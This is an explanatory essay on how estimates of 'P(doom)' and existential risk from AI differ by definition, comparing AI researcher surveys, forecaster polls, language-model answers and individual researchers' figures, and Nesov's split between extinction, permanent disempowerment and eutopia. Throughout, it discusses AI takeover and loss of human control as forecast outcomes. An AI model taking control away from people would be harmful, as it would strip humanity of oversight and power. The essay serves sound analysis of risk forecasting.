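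Nesov mentions an interview in which Ben Mann of Anthropic put his probability of "x-risk" at between 0 and 10%. That estimate is fairly ordinary if Mann meant extinction. But if he meant x-risk in Bostrom's sense, he was giving at least a 90% chance to futures in which humanity avoids any drastic loss of potential, which Nesov considers an unusual claim.

Nesov's readers didn't agree on the terms either. One used "doom" to mean an existential catastrophe caused by AI, so a 20% P(doom) would be consistent with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe only if something other than AI accounted for the remaining 70 to 78 points. Another thought "doom" might cover an event that killed a tenth of the population, in which case P(doom) could be higher than the chance of existential catastrophe. A third wanted to swap the terms, so that "x-risk" would mean everyone dying and "doom" would mean surviving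 with a miserable future.

### Two outcomes in one question

The research group AI Impacts has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues, about 15% of those contacted. Each answered one of three questions about the worst outcomes.

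The general question was how likely it was that "future AI advances" would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. The second question replaced "future AI advances" with people's inability to control future advanced AI systems. The third repeated the general question and added "within the next 100 years".

The general question received 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because some people gave very high answers. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

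The second and third questions are both narrower than the first. If a dictator used obedient AI to rule the whole world permanently, that would count under the first question but not the second, because people never lost control of the AI. A takeover in 150 years would count under the first but not the third. So a consistent person should never give either of the narrower questions a higher probability than the first. But each respondent saw only one of the three questions, so nobody can check whether individuals were consistent.

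The wording made some difference to the group's answers. In the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%, depending on the question. The published version adds a fourth, broader question about the overall effects of AI, and gives a range of 38% to 51% for "at least 10%". The difference between "above 10%" and "at least 10%" matters because people often give round numbers like 10%.

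Respondents had to make a value judgement to answer the broader question, because it covered outcomes that were "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a LessWrong discussion of the results, suggested that answers which looked contradictory might be consistent if some respondents thought severe disempowerment was good. The commenter then realised they had misread which questions were at issue, and explained part of the difference by the 100-year limit instead. But the first suggestion still holds for anyone like Barnett, who could consistently give a high probability to humanity losing power and a low one to anything extremely bad.

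AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. On the general question, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three wordings (1,489 answers), 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

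Neither round shows how much of a respondent's estimate is for extinction. Someone who answers 10% might mean 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse.

It's also unclear which kinds of disempowerment respondents included. "Similarly permanent and severe" compares the loss with extinction, and people disagree about what is as bad as extinction. Portfolio takes the phrase to mean a loss of power that is a catastrophe on the same scale. Someone who reads it that way and thinks life in the Solar System would be a fine outcome won't count that future. Two researchers could therefore accept every number in Nesov's forecast, and one could answer the survey question with 21% and the other with 98%.

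Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of the questions come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some require respondents to assume machines will outperform people at every task. The second complaint is partly about conditional probability. Someone who doubts that such machines will exist, and fears them more than other AI, would give disaster a higher probability when assuming they exist than when not. The general question doesn't include that assumption, but respondents may have carried it over from earlier questions.

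### The same question to other people

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the general question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median fell in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event on this subject, and they picked from bands instead of writing a number. The organisers had also added a parenthesis about AI developing "unimpeded". A person who expects governments to step in could therefore answer 50% to the Harvard question and 10% to the original without changing any belief.

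In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the question in its original wording. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. He doubts that these are independent judgements, because the models were trained on text that includes the surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

He also asked each model for the most likely cause. Loss of control over AI got 88% of the answers, and competitive pressure got 10%. Competitive pressure, which covered firms and armies that hand control to AIs and come to depend on them, is the category closest to gradual disempowerment. But each model gave a single probability for extinction and disempowerment combined, so an answer of competitive pressure could refer to either comfortable dependence or everyone's death.

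### Figures for extinction alone

Some estimates cover extinction but not disempowerment. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 3% for AI experts, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% for general experts on existential risk. The median for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on past questions, was 0.38%. The groups were small, with 88 superforecasters and only 15 general experts, whose median could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.9% and 14%.

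The institute also found that the public's estimates of existential risks from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how it asked the question. People gave much lower figures after seeing examples of the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their estimates may vary less, but this is a reason not to read much into a gap of one or two percentage points.

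In late spring 2026 the institute asked about a different outcome, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to a *Bloomberg* report published in Greek by Insider.gr. An engineered plague could kill that many people and still leave humans fully in charge. Neither of the institute's questions covers the capped future, in which nobody has to die.

Several people inside AI companies have given extinction figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic. In September 2026 he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The newspaper's summary of the story changed this to "this decade", apparently combining Hubinger's number with a date from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and had spoken of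 the end of the decade. The change shortens the period from ten years to about four.

The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews that month in which Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports both figures without a date for either. Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that those who agreed mostly had something to say.

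Christiano made a different claim in the same weeks. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That phrase contains no number and doesn't mention anyone dying, so it isn't an estimate of extinction risk, though the headline might lead a reader to take it as one.

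### One forecaster, two numbers

Duvenaud's 70–80% is among the highest published figures, and how he defines doom in his interview with Wiblin explains why. The written summary of the interview defines it as the destruction of "much of what humanity values". In the conversation, Duvenaud says he means a world in 2100 where he can see that almost everything *he* values is gone. People might not literally be dead in that world. He imagines machines forcibly uploading them as poor copies that are never run.

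Duvenaud's estimate also includes some futures that other people would call good. Competition might produce amazing beings with wonderful lives, which he would find "really cool", but if he, his family and most of humanity died along the way, he would almost consider it doom. When Wiblin asked what his figure would be if he thought a future full of strange, busy, intelligent beings was good, Duvenaud said 5% or 10%, mainly because of the risk that a single stable power would take over and get most values wrong.

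His P(doom) was at least 60 percentage points lower in the answer that counted a future belonging to the winners of a competition as a success, although he expected the same things to happen in both answers.

Estimates also depend on the date they are for. Duvenaud thinks people might enjoy luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grows, and that the frightening part would come later, once land or energy ran short. If that comfortable period lasted until 2110, then 2100 would not look like doom to him, even if people could no longer prevent what came next. On Greaves's definition, the catastrophe would already have happened by 2100, because humanity's prospects would have collapsed even though its living standards had not.

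### Which figures can be compared

The table adds a poll from February 2026 of 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential risk.

| Who answered, and when | What counts | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | No limit | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
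| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Duvenaud, August 2025 | Loss of almost everything he values | 2100 | 70–80% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | About 2036 | Over 10% |

The first two rows make the best comparison because the wording is the same and the respondents published at the same six venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods also describes the rounds of the survey as very similar. The response rate was lower in the later round (10% against 15%), and those who replied may have been more worried than those who didn't.

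The doubling of the median probably overstates how much opinion changed, since the mean rose by only about two points. If many people choose between 5% and 10%, the median can jump from one to the other when a few respondents change their minds. In 2024, 51% of respondents across the three wordings gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached 10%.

The two superforecasting rows can also be compared directly, since both groups answered the same question with the same date. The AI experts thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the other group did.

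Hubinger's probability of human extinction by 2036 is above 10%, so his probability of extinction by 2100 must be too. This puts him well above the median AI expert of 2022. He must also be above the median researcher of December 2024, because every outcome he counts would also count in their question. A low figure would not have allowed these comparisons, because if he had said 1% within a decade, his figure for 2100 could still have been 1% or 60%.

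The 5% median from researchers in 2023 includes disempowerment and has no time limit, while the 3% median from AI experts in 2022 covers only extinction in this century. Because the questions differed, the similar figures don't show that the two groups agree, and the 2-point gap isn't an estimate of the probability of disempowerment. Even if the same people had answered both questions, the difference between the medians might not equal their median estimate for disempowerment.

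The summit attendees' and Duvenaud's estimates use the same date but cover different outcomes. The attendees' question includes permanent disempowerment without the words "severe" or "similarly", so it seems to cover the capped future. Duvenaud might not call that future doom if the things he values survived in it. But his definition could include a future in which a few humans keep control and destroy nearly everything he cares about. So neither figure is an upper bound on the other.

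### Defending one outcome while caring about another

Nesov thinks the confusion often helps people avoid an argument. He describes it as a *motte-and-bailey*, in which someone puts forward the claim they care about (the bailey) but defends a safer claim (the motte) when somebody objects.

An optimist may want people to believe that humanity's future is secure. When someone points out that machines will probably take nearly all the galaxies, she falls back on saying that they probably won't kill everyone. Her low P(doom) is accurate if doom means extinction, but listeners think it covers the whole future.

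A pessimist can do this in the other direction. Suppose he gives 50% to extinction and 45% to moderate disempowerment, and announces a P(doom) of 95%. His audience hears that everyone will almost certainly die. If a critic challenges that, he can say he meant that humanity would lose most of its future, which is much easier to defend at 95% but isn't what frightened the audience.

Nesov gives two cases in which the unstated concern isn't a probability. Someone worried about extinction may argue about existential risk instead, which covers more outcomes and is easier to establish, but the argument then fails with listeners who don't mind disempowerment. Someone who hopes for superintelligence for its own sake may talk about the wealth and stability it will bring. Warnings about extinction will seem to him to miss the point, because wealth was never his reason for wanting superintelligence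 and he accepts some risk of extinction.

The same confusion arises when critics of Yudkowsky answer that AIs might care just enough to leave people some sunlight. Nesov thinks that many of Yudkowsky's arguments still hold despite this answer, since they suggest that people will lose nearly everything else. If the critics are right, they have refuted his conclusion about extinction, but they have given no reason to expect eutopia.

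A commenter on Nesov's argument offered a kinder explanation, which doesn't require anyone to be evasive. The people who first worked on existential risk cared about the distant future almost as much as the present, and they had little need to define their terms among themselves. After ChatGPT came out, many people joined who cared much more about the next few decades, and they naturally used P(doom) for what worried them. This seems to explain at least as well why the word has several meanings, though Nesov's argument better explains why a particular speaker doesn't distinguish between them.

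### Why the middle fills up

Nesov also suspects that people, presumably including himself, give permanent disempowerment too much probability because two different feelings push them towards it.

People who want humanity to survive feel pressure to lower their probability of extinction, while those who doubt that AIs would share the galaxies with anyone as weak as humans feel pressure to lower their probability of eutopia. Someone who feels both pressures can satisfy them by moving probability from both outcomes to disempowerment, which lies between them. Disempowerment is also easy to accept because people can describe the same outcome as humanity being "OK", since it survives, or "doomed" to permanent disempowerment.

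His remedy is an exercise. Set permanent disempowerment to almost nothing, by decree, and ask where its probability should go.

If the 77% is removed and the other three outcomes keep their proportions of 20 to 1 to 2, extinction rises to about 87%, worse fates to 4% and eutopia to 9%. This calculation only rescales the rest of the original forecast. The exercise is more useful when people have to give reasons for each shift in probability.

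Suppose Petra and Joel both accept Nesov's forecast, including its 77% for the middle outcome. Petra believes in the middle mostly because she can't imagine AIs giving away galaxies. If she has to rule that outcome out, she moves 70 of its points to extinction and 7 to eutopia, for totals of 90% and 9%. Joel believes in the middle mostly because he thinks AIs trained on human writing won't want to kill us. He moves 27 points to extinction and 50 to eutopia, for totals of 47% and 52%. Both leave worse fates at 1%. They started with the same numbers, but Petra expected the AIs to be barely kind enough to spare us, while Joel expected them to be almost kind enough to give us eutopia.

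Without the middle, Joel also has to argue that AIs will hand over a large part of the universe if he wants to say that people will probably be all right. If Petra still doubts that AIs will do this, she has to conclude that nearly everyone who shares her doubts should expect to die.

Nesov's argument that AIs would spare people because doing so takes few resources seems to put him nearer to Petra. If sparing people took many resources, AIs with so little concern for them would be unlikely to do it, and most of the 77% would shift to extinction. His low figure for extinction therefore depends heavily on a small share of resources being enough for people to live comfortably.

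Nesov presents the exercise as practice in strengthening arguments. Its results are not forecasts, because it assumes that AIs won't leave people a small share, which may be false. If that middle outcome is likely, excluding it makes a forecaster's estimates less accurate. The exercise can expose a bad reason for expecting the middle outcome, but that doesn't show the outcome is unlikely.

### Whether to keep the word

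Some readers thought Nesov was exaggerating the ambiguity. One pointed out that hardly anyone who says "doom" means a future where humanity is free and flourishing and alien machines get a modest part of the galaxies. Nesov agreed that he had overstated that point. The correction barely changes his own forecast, in which most of the disempowerment is strong, but it narrows what someone else's P(doom) could mean.

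Another reader thought the middle didn't deserve a category, because an AI that takes most of the universe but respects our boundaries would be threading "an incredibly fine needle". Extinction and existential catastrophe, this reader argued, would therefore have almost the same probability in practice. Nesov replied that the reader's forecast can't settle what a word means, because the reader will have to use the word with people who expect something else. That seems right, because if the meaning of "doom" changes with the speaker's view of the future, two people can't use it to find out that their views differ.

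The same reader objected to Bostrom's term "existential risk". When people call a war existential for a country, they mean that it could destroy the country, not that it could spoil its chances of expansion. The reader thought most people now use Bostrom's term in this ordinary way, and compared him to Richard Dawkins, who coined the word "meme" and lost control of its meaning. Nesov would rather keep the original meaning of "existential risk", as a reminder that decisions made in the next few years could affect the far future. Both have a point, but a pollster who wants to know what people expect can't rely on a term whose meaning is disputed.

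Nesov thinks meaningful use of "doom" is hopeless, and several others would also drop the word. One says that a single probability doesn't distinguish a future where AIs take people apart for their atoms from one where people live very good lives while most of the universe goes to waste. Preventing these two futures probably requires different work. Another reader notes that "the probability that we're doomed" can also mean the probability that disaster is already unavoidable, which may be far lower than the probability that it will happen.

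A third suggested four outcomes in place of one: humans either die out or remain, and the future contains either a great deal of value or very little. This scheme makes sense of Duvenaud's two figures. He mostly expects humans to lose out to something more competitive, and his figure depends on whether he thinks the winners' lives would be worth much. The scheme also shows why an extinction figure isn't always a minimum for existential catastrophe, since worthy successors could replace humanity and realise its potential, at least as Greaves understands extinction.

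Some people defend P(doom) as a useful shorthand for whether someone takes the danger seriously at all, and it is harmless in that role as long as nobody uses it to decide what to do. An essayist who used to give 12% in private, with caveats, has stopped giving figures because of the conclusions people draw from them. He imagines being asked in 1900 for his P(doom) from the greenhouse effect. He says 20%, and the questioner concludes that he must support a ban on all heavy machinery. But a person can believe that burning coal has a 20% chance of doing terrible damage without thinking that the damage would be human extinction, or that a ban is the right response.

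Nesov wants people to say what they think about permanent disempowerment or to give probabilities for both extinction and existential catastrophe. Leaving aside worthy successors, someone who gives only a 20% chance of extinction could put existential catastrophe anywhere from 20% to 100%. A single figure is informative only if it is extreme. A 95% chance of extinction leaves only 5% for all other outcomes, and a 3% chance of existential catastrophe means the chance of extinction is at most 3%.

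### What an estimate has to state

Christiano gave separate probabilities in 2023 for an AI takeover, for mass death, and for humanity irreversibly damaging its future. Separate figures let readers apply their own definition of doom. To compare one person's estimate with another's, they would need to know:

1. **The outcomes.** The forecaster should give separate figures for extinction, for fates worse than disempowerment, for permanent disempowerment, and for eutopia.
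2. **The size of the loss.** "Disempowerment" could mean that humanity gets one star or half the galaxies, and the people in it could be rich or starving.
3. **Who counts as humanity.** Uploaded people, minds that began as human, and artificial heirs may or may not be on the list.
4. **The dates.** One is the deadline for the event. The other is the year in which to judge how things turned out, which matters when a permanent loss does no visible harm for a century.
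5. **The cause.** The figure may cover everything AI leads to, including a human dictator who uses it, or only the loss of control over AI.
6. **The conditions.** Some figures assume that superintelligence arrives, or that nobody slows it down.
7. **The people.** For a survey, readers need the exact question, when respondents answered it, how they came to take part, how many replied, and whether the result is a mean or a median.

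Nesov's forecast does well on the first item and fairly well on the second and third. It gives no time frame, so his 20% for extinction can't be directly compared with Hubinger's 10% for the next ten years.
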